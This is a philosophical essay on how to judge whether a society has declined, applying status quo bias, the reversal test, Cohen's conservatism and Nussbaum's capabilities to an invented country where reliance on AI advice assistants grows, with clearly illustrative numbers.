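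Sauer argues that we can speak of moral progress without moral facts or a final destination. Some philosophers think progress does require moral facts, because societies that started out disagreeing and gradually came to share values must have been discovering something. Sauer replies that there is strong evidence of basic moral agreement across cultures and periods, so there is no great convergence to explain. Duvenaud is also an anti-realist, but he suspects that moral progress is an illusion. Their disagreement depends less on whether moral facts exist than on whether generations share enough values to judge one another.

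Different generations sometimes judge a change by the same standard. Sauer separates a change in a society's values from a change in how well it lives up to the values it already had. Following the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, he suspects that most moral progress is of the second kind. Suppose a country has always professed equality before the law, and its courts stop favouring the rich. The generation that wrote the law and the generation that enforced it can both call this an improvement. Decline can take the same form. If people still say that judges should weigh each case for themselves, but judges increasingly sign whatever a program drafts, the country is failing by a standard it still holds. Claims of this kind don't require choosing between old and new values, and they are probably the most promising for a writer who wants to show an unnoticed decline.

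### What neutral models of culture test

Some changes in culture may have no direction at all. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random Drift and Culture Change*, borrowed a model from genetics to describe them. In each round, every person copies the choice of someone picked at random from the round before, except for a few who invent something new. Nobody prefers one choice to another, yet the shares still move. If 10 of 100 babies are called Clara, the expected number in the next round is also 10, but chance alone will often make it 7 or 13. For a choice with share *p* among *N* people, the typical random movement in one round is

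√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

Over many rounds, most new choices die out and a few become very common through luck. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan found this pattern of a few common choices and many rare ones in first names, prehistoric pottery and technology patents. They concluded that many cultural choices may involve no judgement of value. The pattern doesn't prove this, because people with strong but opposing tastes can produce a similar one.

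The model tests for the absence of selection, meaning that no choice has an advantage in being copied, and not for whether the outcome is better or worse. A random change can still be a loss. For example, the inhabitants of a small island might lose a useful way of building boats because the two people who knew it happened to have no apprentices. Hand-washing and cigarettes both spread because something favoured them, but only hand-washing did people good. "Neutral" in the model therefore describes how a change came about, whereas calling a change neutral drift, rather than progress or loss, is a judgement of its worth. Hanson uses "drift" in yet another sense, which includes activists' deliberate efforts to promote new norms.

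### Applying the tests to the AI assistants

Random copying cannot explain the rise from 5% to 60% in the invented country. With a million adults and one round of copying a year, chance would typically move the share by no more than about 0.2 percentage points in fifteen years. Even if everyone copied the same 300 celebrities, chance would typically account for only about 11 points. So something favoured the assistants. They may have given good advice, or they may just have been free and already installed on every phone, but we cannot tell which from the model.

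Comparing the baselines requires a different measure, because the use of AI assistants would be zero in a world without AI. Suppose the share of adults who talk over decisions such as changing jobs with another person fell from 80% to 50%, and would have fallen to 65% without AI as more people looked things up online. The share fell 30 points compared with the past, and AI accounts for 15 of those points. There is no obvious threshold for an acceptable share, since few people have a view on how many adults ought to ask a friend before changing jobs.

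We should expect people who grew up with the assistants to approve of the change and many of their grandparents to disapprove. It would be more informative if the young users began to say they wished they had learned to decide without help, or if the grandparents tried the assistants and changed their minds.

Kitcher's approach starts from the problems people had before. If people who had nobody sensible to ask and could not afford a lawyer or counsellor now get sound advice, both generations can recognise an improvement. The country may also have a new problem if people ring their relatives less or cannot explain their own choices. Both findings would be valid, but access to advice and closeness between relatives are different functions, and the evidence for each does not show how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

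## Using the reversal test to check for status quo bias

When grandparents in the invented country say that asking a machine for advice is worse than asking a sister, they may have a good reason, or they may just be used to asking sisters. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the existing one, without a reason that would still apply if it weren't. If the grandparents would have defended the machines just as warmly had they grown up with them, their disapproval is weak evidence against the machines.

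### An experiment with an inheritance

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them at business school. In one version of a question, students imagined inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and switching would cost next to nothing. Each student saw only one version.

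When all four options were new, 32% of the students chose municipal bonds. When the money was already in municipal bonds, 47% chose them, and when it was in something else, 21% did. The groups were small (only 19 students saw the version with the 47% result), and some options didn't follow this pattern. But in 46 of 66 comparisons across six questions of this kind, students chose an option most often when it was the existing one and least often when another option was. The researchers estimated that an option that would attract half the students in a choice between two new options attracts about 59% when it is the existing one. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication with two online samples of just over 300 Americans each, found the effect in three of four questions, including the inheritance, but no substantial effect in a question about the colour of a car.

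Another of the original questions is closer to the problem of judging social change because its answer lies on a scale. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They all read the same facts about demand, but the previous commissioner's allocation to the town varied. On average, students gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when he had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. Some of them may have assumed that he knew what he was doing, which would be a sensible reason to stay near his figure, but it is harder to find such a reason for keeping inherited bonds.

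### How the reversal test works

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check moral arguments for this bias. They had in mind people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a medically safe method. Most of these people would presumably also think it bad to lower intelligence. If so, they believe that humanity already happens to be about as clever as it should be. The test has four steps:

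1. Name the quantity that would change.
2. Ask whether changing it in the proposed direction would make things worse overall.
3. Ask the same about a change in the opposite direction.
4. If both changes would make things worse, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.

Write V(x) for how good things are when the quantity is at level x. Someone who rejects small changes in both directions is claiming that the present level, x₀, is a local optimum:

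V(x₀) > V(x₀ + d) and V(x₀) > V(x₀ − d), for any small d

On a curve with a single peak, only one level meets this condition. It would be a coincidence if society were already there, unless something had brought it there. So anyone who defends the present level needs to give a reason. If she has none, we should suspect status quo bias, though she could still be right by luck.

She can also pass the test by welcoming the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes giving parents genetic control over their children's traits, but he seems to think parents already have too much influence, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. They are more critical of the US President's Council on Bioethics. In a 2004 report, the Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less and added that it would not wish for shorter ones either, but it never explained why current lifespans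 should be about right.

### Reasons for keeping the present level

Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of reason that could answer the challenge. The first is evolutionary adaptation. If a proportionally larger or smaller heart had worked better, people with such hearts would probably have left more descendants. This argument fails where conditions have changed. Our taste for sugar, for example, helped when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity. Evolution also favours reproduction, which is different from a good life. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, objects that our inclination to keep what exists probably has some adaptive value of its own. That may be a fair defence of talking over a marriage or a move with relatives, which people have done for a very long time, but not of having 5% of adults consult an AI assistant, because 5% was only the level a new technology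 had reached when researchers first surveyed its use.

Transition costs can also justify keeping the status quo. Hardly anyone doubts that metric units are better than American ones, but for the United States the burden of switching might outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord also imagine making everyone four inches taller. People would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit, so it is reasonable to leave heights alone. But the benefits of a better state can continue permanently after the one-time transition costs.

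The argument from risk is that a change may do great harm even if it will probably do some good. If a change has a 90% chance of a gain worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 200, its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11, and we should reject it. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone is not a reason to reject a change, since the results may also be better than expected. The case for caution is stronger when people could not undo the change.

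The last reason concerns effects on particular people. On some moral views, we should benefit the people who exist or will exist anyway, but we have no duty to create better-off people. A drastic enhancement might also replace an existing person with someone else. Bostrom and Ord answer that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. In the invented country, the particular person might be an aunt whose nieces used to ring her for advice and now ask a machine. Her loss counts against any use of the assistants, including by the first 5% of users, so it is a reason to prefer 0%.

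### Is 5% the right level of AI advice?

Someone who objects to the rise from 5% to 60% should therefore say whether 0% would have been better still. If she thinks so, she passes the test, though she has to accept that some people with nobody else to ask would go without advice. If she thinks 0% would be worse, she needs a reason for stopping at 5%, such as that the first users were the people who had nobody else. This is the right kind of reason because it depends on people's needs, not on the existing level. It also commits her to whatever figure matches those needs, so if a survey found that 12% of adults had nobody to ask, she should prefer 12% to 5%.

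Failing the test would not show that she was wrong about the rise to 60%. Imagine that we could score how well the country lives at each level of use:

| Share of adults who consult an AI assistant | 0% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the country lives (invented score) | 50 | 54 | 62 | 40 |

In this example, a critic who opposed every increase above 5% would be mistaken, since 20% is better, but she would be right that life in the country is worse at 60% than it was at 5%. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. A claim of decline requires only that the later state be worse than the earlier one, even if the earlier one was far from ideal.

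Kulveit and colleagues can use the same defence. They don't claim present institutions are just, so they could say people ought to have more influence over the economy than they do now, and that having less would be worse. The reversal test is a problem only for someone who thinks people today have exactly the right amount of influence.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for people who still think they have good reason to keep things as they are. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would add new poison to keep intelligence where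 it was.

The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without being poisoned. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone who would take the therapy and leave the water clean has a strong reason to favour enhancement in the ordinary case too. The argument works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level or whatever happens if nobody acts. People act to keep the present level when the water is poisoned, then do nothing when the poison clears. By then they have also taken risks and transition costs into account, so it is hard to raise them again as objections.

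Now suppose that 60% of adults in the invented country had always consulted AI assistants, and that the companies running them were about to go bankrupt, which would cut the share to 5%. Would the critic want the government to pay for a public assistant to keep the share at 60%? She opposes the rise from 5% to 60% in the actual country, so if she would, she seems to favour whichever level exists. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015) treats such a switch as good evidence of the bias. If she would let the share fall, her objection doesn't depend on which level came first.

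People who had relied on assistants all their lives might have no practice in deciding without them and no friends who expected to be asked. For their sake, the critic could want to keep the 60% and still think that a country which had always been at 5% would be better off. To set such transition costs aside, Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side overnight, change the road signs and give every driver vivid memories of driving on the right. A similar genie could restore everyone's practice and friendships along with the 5%. If the critic would still want to keep the 60%, transition costs can't be her reason.

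In the second stage of the full test, the companies recover while the public assistant is still running, and use is about to rise to 80%. Should the government close the public assistant to keep the share at 60%? If not, there is a case for having gone from 60% to 80% without any bankruptcy. But the double reversal test is weaker here than in the case of intelligence, where the equivalent step is to poison a water supply, which would be absurd. Governments often close services that people no longer need, so someone who worries about dependence could reasonably support closing the assistant.

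### Does what exists deserve extra weight?

Both tests assume that it is a mistake to prefer something because it exists. The left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argued that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, as well as for the amount of value it has.

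Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with a case in which Michelangelo has carved *David* from a unique material and could reuse that material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone. A large enough gain can outweigh this bias, and Cohen thought that justice always does. Even then, we should regret what we have lost.

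Nebel argues that people can partly answer the reversal test by pointing to existing ways of life that are worth keeping. Raising intelligence and lowering it might both damage these ways of life, which would be a reason to avoid either change. The answer is partial because the benefits of greater intelligence might still matter more than the damage.

In the invented country, Cohen's principle would protect the practice of talking decisions over with another person, which fell from 80% of adults to 50%. This decline would count against the assistants even if they gave slightly better advice. The principle would not protect the 5% figure or give a reason to object to people who ask an assistant and then ring their sister anyway. After fifteen years, though, people will have built new practices around the assistants, and if some of these are valuable, the principle gives a reason to keep them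 too. It can show that the country lost something worth regretting, but not which state is better, because it favours the old practices at the start and the new ones at the end.

Critics suspect that Cohen has merely turned a bias into a theory. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* makes this charge, arguing that people are known to irrationally prefer keeping things as they are. Experiments on this bias give the charge only limited support. They found the bias in choices about bonds and office buildings, which few people cherish, so they do not show that cherishing a marriage or a family custom is a mistake.

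Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, offers a more useful reply. He argues that we can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. *David* would then be worth more than a new statue, and we would need no special rule for existing things. Pugh and colleagues also think that history explains much of why we object to losing such things, since we would mind less if Michelangelo destroyed an *Eve* that he had finished the day before. If they are right, a family's custom of deciding things together over several generations has a historical claim to preservation that a habit formed around a five-year-old app lacks.

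Nebel himself warns that people may give Cohen's principle too much weight and use it to rationalise what they already prefer, which is most dangerous when the existing state is unjust. For example, a daughter who could never take a job without her father's approval might be glad if that custom ended.

### Changes without a scale, and judges who change

The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, and many changes in values don't involve one. If people start taking their troubles to a therapist instead of a priest, it is unclear what a move in the opposite direction would be. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe.

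One way around this is to divide a change into parts we can measure and run the test on each. For the assistants, the parts could be how many people consult them, how many follow the advice without checking it, and how often people phone their relatives. But the best level of one part may depend on the others. Having 60% of adults consult an assistant may be harmless if nearly all of them think the advice over, but very harmful if hardly any do. A critic who says 60% is too high should therefore state what she assumes about the other parts.

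The change may also alter the values of the people who run the test. Users of the assistants may come to want quick, private answers where their grandparents wanted sympathy. Nebel asks whether it would be better for him to be a great basketball player or a decent philosopher. As a basketball player he would care more about sport and less about philosophy, and he sees no reason to ignore the attitudes he has now. By the same reasoning, a grandmother could reasonably prefer the country at 5% and her grandson the country at 60%, so the reversal test does not solve the problem of the judge.

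We can at least give both generations the same test and compare their answers. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar study of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% wanted to keep it and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% wanted to keep it and 5.8% preferred the reliable one. Some households may have adapted to the supply they had, so the result doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. But if grandparents and grandchildren each favored their own level this strongly, neither group's preference would be good evidence that its level was better.

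### Two opposite errors about loss

The scientists Pauly described underrated the loss of fish because they compared current stocks only with the ones they first knew. People with status quo bias overrate a loss because they are attached to what they have. A writer who warns of decline can accuse the public of judging from too recent a baseline, as the scientists did, and the public can reply that the writer has status quo bias.

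The same person can make both errors at different times. Before the assistants spread, she may exaggerate how bad it would be to lose the old habits. Fifteen years later she has new habits, and the same bias leads her to defend the assistants while she forgets what life was like without them. Status quo bias therefore exaggerates the loss for people who still live by the old ways or think of them as normal, and helps hide it from everyone else.

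Someone with a shifted baseline is wrong about what the past was like, while someone with status quo bias may know the past well but compare it unfairly with the present. Three survey questions could help separate these errors. They use the share of adults who talk decisions over with another person, and the researchers label one of two imaginary towns "as now".

| Question in year fifteen | Shifted baseline | Status quo bias |
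|---|---|---|
| What was the share fifteen years ago? | Guesses are too close to today's 50% | Guesses may be accurate |
| Is today's 50% a loss, now that you know it was 80%? | More people say yes than before they knew | Answers change little |
| Would you rather live in a town with 80% or one with 50%? | Answers stay the same whichever town is "as now" | More people choose the town that is "as now" |

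Suppose one group of young adults guesses that the share used to be 55%, and 20% of them say that something has been lost. A second group first learns the true figure of 80%, and 45% of them say that something has been lost. The 25-point difference comes from not knowing the past. Suppose young adults also choose between two towns. When neither town has a label, 45% prefer the one where more people talk to each other. This rises to 60% when that town is labeled "as now" and falls to 30% when the other one is. The 30-point swing comes from the label, so these young adults both misjudge the past and favor whichever town is labeled as the present.

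Researchers should ask the grandparents the same questions. If they guess that the share used to be 95%, they are idealising the past, and researchers can correct them with the survey from that time. If they guess 80% and prefer the more talkative town whatever its label, neither a mistaken memory nor the label explains their disapproval, and critics would have to answer their reasons. The young adults' most useful answer is the 45% they gave when they knew both figures and saw no label, although fifteen years with the assistants may have shaped what they want from a town.

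## Using capability lists and shared agreement as a standard

Young adults in the invented country may say they are happy with how they make decisions because they decide well, or because they have stopped wanting what they can no longer have. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has narrowed to fit what is available. People with adaptive preferences can be content and still have lost something, so we cannot tell from a satisfaction survey whether the country has declined. Some philosophers therefore want a standard that does not depend on how satisfied people feel. The best-known candidate is a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be.

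### How preferences adapt

The political theorist Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour. In Elster's account, the fox neither plans this change of mind nor notices it, unlike a Stoic who trains himself to want less. Elster also separates adaptation from learning. A woman who has lived in both the country and the city may prefer the city because she now knows more, in which case moving back to the country would not change her mind. If she instead prefers whichever place she lives in, she has only adapted to it.

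The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen is more concerned with people who have gone without something all their lives. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) describes his argument that many women's preferences have adjusted to their second-class status. A woman whose family never let her go to school may not miss it. If her government asked only how satisfied she was, it would find no reason to change anything, so measures of satisfaction tend to favour the status quo.

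Both patterns could appear in the invented country. A grandfather whose sister stopped ringing once she had an assistant may tell himself that her advice was never much good, as Elster's fox would. His granddaughter's case is closer to Sen's, because she has never had a relative to confide in and so has no lost habit to play down. Suppose an aunt offered to listen. If the granddaughter came to prefer her, her earlier contentment with the assistant would have been a poor guide. If she went back to the assistant after a year of confiding in the aunt, it would be harder to call her preference adaptive. Critics need a check like this, or they could dismiss every satisfied user as someone who has adapted.

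People's choices are an unreliable substitute for their reports of how they feel. *Position*, a 2026 paper arguing that developers should align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, gives passive scrolling and late-night videos as examples. People make these choices in the moment, on systems that companies built to profit from them, while telling researchers that they value autonomy, competence and close relationships. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. A company could truthfully report rising use and satisfaction without showing that anyone was better off.

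### What people do and what they can do

In his 1979 lectures *Equality of What?*, Sen proposed comparing people by their capabilities instead, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. A capability is what a person is really able to do or be, whether or not she chooses to. Sen uses the term "functioning" for what she actually does or is. Equal resources do not guarantee equal capabilities, because someone in a wheelchair needs more money than others to get around equally well. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) stresses that the person must also be free to decide which of her options to use, and for what purpose.

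In the invented survey, the fall from 80% to 50% in adults who talk decisions over with someone is a change in what people do, which may differ from the change in what they could do. If 78% still have someone who would gladly listen, and many of them prefer the assistant, the country has lost very little capability. If only 55% have anyone left to ask, it has lost a good deal. Researchers would need to ask "Is there someone who would give you an hour for this?" as well as "Did you ring anyone?"

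Free choices can also add up to a loss of capability. When people stop asking friends for advice, those friends have less practice at giving it, and perhaps less expectation that anyone will listen to them. People who still want to talk may then find it harder, even though nobody has forbidden it.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen never said which capabilities matter most. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did, starting from the question of what a life needs in order to be worthy of human dignity. Her list has ten items:

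1. **Life:** living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. **Bodily health:** having good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using one's mind with the help of an adequate education and with freedom of expression and religion.
5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving and forming attachments without fear stunting them.
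6. **Practical reason:** forming an idea of what is good and thinking critically about how to plan one's life.
7. **Affiliation:** living with others and caring about them, and having their respect as an equal.
8. **Other species:** living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play:** laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in political decisions, and owning property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

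Nussbaum argues that society should guarantee every citizen a minimum level, or threshold, of each capability. She lets each society set the details, but holds that a country is not fully just if it leaves people below any threshold, however rich it is. Governments may have to set temporary priorities, but she still counts neglecting one capability to promote the others as a failure of justice.

Nussbaum's standard requires every person to reach the threshold, so a national average cannot show that a country has met it. For example, if the threshold for some capability is 60, and nine people score 74 while a tenth scores 34, the average is 70 even though the tenth person is far below the minimum.

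### Agreement among people who disagree

Nussbaum thinks that people with very different beliefs could accept her list. She draws on the American philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people who hold different moral or religious doctrines agree on political principles, each for their own reasons. For example, a Christian might value practical reason because she believes God gave people a conscience, while an atheist might value it because he thinks adults should run their own lives.

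In an overlapping consensus, each group believes in the principle and would keep to it even after gaining power. Rawls contrasted this with a compromise that lasts only as long as the balance of power, such as religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other because neither side could win, and either would have ended toleration if it had become strong enough.

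Asking for capabilities rather than functionings makes agreement easier. Nussbaum gives the example of the Amish, a Christian community who think it wrong to take part in politics. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their faith.

If people do agree in this way, someone can claim that a society has declined without choosing between the grandparents' values and the grandchildren's. Rawls's contrast also matters here because AI may change who holds power. Suppose technology companies accept a right to human advice only because regulators are stronger than they are. If AI reverses that, the companies may abandon the right just when people need it. An overlapping consensus should survive that shift. But Nussbaum gives philosophical reasons why people could endorse her list, not evidence that they do. Rawls also limited the consensus to doctrines he considered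 reasonable, so he did not expect everyone to join it.

### Scoring the invented country

Suppose researchers score a typical adult on five capabilities, each from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 60. All the numbers are invented.

| Capability | At 5% use | At 60% use | Change | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | 64 | 76 | +12 | Medical advice at any hour |
| Senses, imagination and thought | 70 | 75 | +5 | Patient explanations of difficult subjects |
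| Practical reason | 66 | 56 | −10 | Less practice in weighing one's own choices |
| Affiliation | 75 | 67 | −8 | Fewer people to confide in |
| Control over one's environment | 62 | 66 | +4 | Help with contracts and official appeals |

Whether this is a decline depends on how we combine the scores.

Under the no-gains rule, the country has declined only if at least one score falls and none rises. Three scores rose, so we cannot call the change a decline. We cannot call it progress either, because two scores fell.

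Under the threshold rule, the country has declined if any capability falls below its threshold. Practical reason fell from 66 to 56, so the country has declined.

To calculate a **weighted sum**, we multiply each change by a weight for how much that capability matters and add the results. A negative total is a decline. With equal weights, the total is 12 + 5 − 10 − 8 + 4 = +3, a slight improvement. If practical reason and affiliation count double, the total is 12 + 5 − 20 − 16 + 4 = −15, a decline.

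| Rule | Verdict | What people have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| No gains | Not a decline | The list, and the direction in which each score moved |
| Threshold | Decline | The list, and a threshold for each capability |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Slight improvement | The list, scores on a common scale, and every weight |
| Weighted sum, double weight for practical reason and affiliation | Decline | The same |

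The weighted sum requires the most contested input, which is how much each capability counts. In this example, the verdict changes once practical reason and affiliation count about 17% more than the other three. Someone who cares most about family and someone who cares most about health would have to agree on the weights to within that margin, and an overlapping consensus was meant to spare them such arguments. They would also have to agree that a ten-point change in practical reason is as large as a ten-point change in health.

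The threshold rule needs less agreement, but its result here depends on where the threshold for practical reason is set. The country would still be above a threshold of 55. With a threshold of 70, it would already have been below before the assistants spread, so it would not have crossed the threshold even though practical reason got worse.

The threshold rule can also classify both a change and its reversal as declines. Suppose the threshold for health were 70. The rise in health from 64 to 76 would then end one injustice, while the fall in practical reason would begin another. If the country gave up its assistants and every score returned to its old level, health would drop below 70, and we would have to call that a decline as well. But a change and its reversal cannot both make things worse overall. We can therefore use the threshold rule to show that a country has begun to fail its citizens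 in a new way, but not to decide which of two situations is better when each involves failure on a different capability.

The no-gains rule needs the least agreement, but few changes will count as a decline under it. If each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall in about one case in 1,000. A longer list makes a decline harder to establish under this rule and easier under the threshold rule, since there are more thresholds to cross. Both critics and defenders of AI could therefore get the answer they wanted by adding items to the list.

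Ruan proposes a mixed standard in which gains in one part of life can make up for losses in another, unless a loss crosses a critical threshold. In the example, a threshold of 60 for practical reason would determine the result, while with a threshold of 55 the result would depend on the weights. Ruan sets this out in words rather than equations, arguing that formulas should follow the choices about values and not conceal them. That is sensible, but it leaves the thresholds and weights for someone else to choose.

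### Who decides what goes on the list

Sen has refused to draw up a single list of capabilities for all purposes. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, argues that measuring poverty and assessing human rights, for example, call for different selections and weights. He thinks people should choose these through public discussion in each context. A "fixed and final" list would take no account of what they learn later.

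Nussbaum replies that nobody can judge whether a society is just without saying which freedoms matter. Rich donors' freedom to fund political campaigns makes other people's votes worth less. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust in itself. When she raised such cases in a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good but people can misuse it, as men can misuse their strength. Nussbaum was not satisfied. The invented country gives her view some support. AI assistants there add options every day, so someone who counted options without ranking them would find steady improvement even if people could no longer plan their own lives.

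The two positions are closer than they sound. Nussbaum calls her own list open to revision, and Sen clearly gives great importance to health, education and political liberty. Sen's objection still matters for claims of decline, because a list that Nussbaum wrote to guide constitutions may not be the best one for judging advice from machines. But whichever list researchers choose, they have to use the same one at both dates so that the results are comparable. If the public adds an eleventh item in year ten, researchers need to score year zero on it too.

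Other critics question Nussbaum's authority to write the list. Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, examines whether Nussbaum's method covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* mentions Jaggar's related criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* identifies a main argument for the list, based on intuitions about what is good, and a supporting one, based on a Kantian procedure. It concludes that both fail as the basis for a global ethic and proposes justifying the list through discussion instead, which brings it closer to Sen's position.

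The idea of adaptive preference makes Jaggar's worry more serious. If a villager rejects an item on the list, a philosopher can say that her preferences have adapted to her situation, and then nothing she says can count against the list. A writer on AI could dismiss what contented users say the same way. This problem doesn't show that any item is wrong, since practical reason may be worth protecting even if a philosopher has too much say in defining it. But anyone who sets aside a person's objection needs independent evidence of adaptation, for example that she changed her mind once she had a real alternative.

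Some critics also suspect that the list presents Western values as universal. Nussbaum answers that people in every culture ask what they are able to do and be. She also keeps the items abstract so that each nation can put them into practice in its own way. For example, she thinks Germany's rules on free speech suit its history but might be too restrictive in the United States. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She wants to persuade other countries, and would support sanctions or military action only against very grave crimes.

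The list's abstract wording makes it easier to agree on, but it also makes it harder to judge whether a particular change is a loss. Suppose one family thinks a son reasons well when he works out a decision alone, and another thinks he does so when he gives weight to his elders' views. Both can agree that practical reason belongs on the list. If he follows an assistant's advice instead, the first family may object that he didn't think for himself, and the second that he asked the wrong adviser. If he only uses the assistant to find facts before he decides, the first may see no loss. Their agreement on the list doesn't guarantee that they would agree on a score of 56.

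Supporters of the standard can state it in advance, give reasons for it and apply it to people who disagree with them, so it is not arbitrary in the way that "whatever my generation is used to" would be. But those reasons support the broad items on the list much better than they support any exact threshold, and the threshold rule needs exact thresholds.

### What UNDP found when it asked about AI

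The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used Sen's ideas in its Human Development Reports for decades, and the 2025 edition, *A matter of choice*, applies them to AI. It rejects the assumption that people always lose agency when they hand a decision to a machine. Someone who leaves weather forecasting to a computer can make better choices about when to plant crops. But if a machine decides irrevocably whether someone is a combatant or a civilian, that person cannot know which ordinary action, such as carrying a backpack, will count against them, so they have hardly any freedom left. UNDP would therefore judge each use of AI by whether it expands or reduces people's agency and freedom.

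In the invented country, this approach would distinguish a man who asks an assistant what three jobs pay from one who asks which job to take and accepts the answer. Both are in the survey's 60%. The first probably has more capability than he would without the assistant, while the second may have less if he could no longer make the choice himself.

For the report, UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Most answered by telephone, but people in Germany and the United States answered online. About 20% already used AI, and in countries below the top development group about two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. More people expected AI to augment their work (61%) than to automate it (51%).

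UNDP also asked people how much freedom of choice and control they felt they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI became part of daily life. It counted answers of 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale as high.

| Countries by level of human development | High control now | High control expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| High | 56.5% | 57.5% |
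| Very high | 45.4% | 32.1% |

The share of people with a strong sense of control was expected to fall by 13 percentage points in the most developed countries and to barely change in the other country groups. Younger people expected to lose less control than older people did. UNDP says the causes are unclear but suggests that people in the richest countries may be more worried because they have seen more of AI.

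These figures are about expectations, so they are not evidence that people have already lost control. They are also measures of feeling, which Sen gave good reasons to distrust. If someone repeats the survey in 2030 and finds no fall, people may have kept their control, or they may have lost some and adjusted to it. Similarly, young people may have a better outlook because they are more skilled with AI, or because they expect less control than their grandparents did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the answers with what people can actually decide, for example by measuring their influence over institutions.

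UNDP's Human Development Index (HDI) would not settle the question either. It gives equal weight to health, education and income, and does not measure whether people can plan their own lives or have friends to confide in. If the invented country's incomes and schooling held steady while people lived longer, its HDI would rise even as practical reason fell from 66 to 56.

### When AI changes the agreement

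AI could also lead people to agree on a standard. UNDP reports a comparison of ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. ChatGPT was culturally closest to the most developed countries. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT changes anyone's values, but if hundreds of millions of people consult assistants with a similar outlook before serious decisions, they may gradually start to understand practical reason or affiliation in similar ways.

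Such agreement would look stronger than it was. Part of the appeal of an overlapping consensus is that people reach the same principle from different starting points. If ten neighbours give the same reason for a belief because they all heard it from the same assistant, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one neighbour's opinion. The Christian and the atheist might still value practical reason for different reasons but agree on what it requires because the same assistant had explained it to both.

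Thresholds could also move. Suppose that in year fifteen the citizens of the invented country lower the threshold for practical reason from 60 to 50, because "nobody decides these things alone any more". The score of 56 would then be acceptable, although nobody would be reasoning any better. Like the shift in Pauly's baseline, the lower threshold would hide the decline.

One remedy is to write down the capability list, the thresholds and the scoring method before the change, and to judge year fifteen by them. The citizens of year fifteen can then see that their country has fallen below the level they used to require. But a standard written in advance also preserves its writers' mistakes, which is the familiar objection to fixing values permanently.

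A partial remedy is to allow additions to the list but no removals. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets Nussbaum this way, holding that removing a central capability from the list violates human dignity. Nussbaum herself allows deletions. Even under a ban on removals, the words "practical reason" could stay on the list while the threshold of 60 shifted, and that shift would be the easiest to miss.

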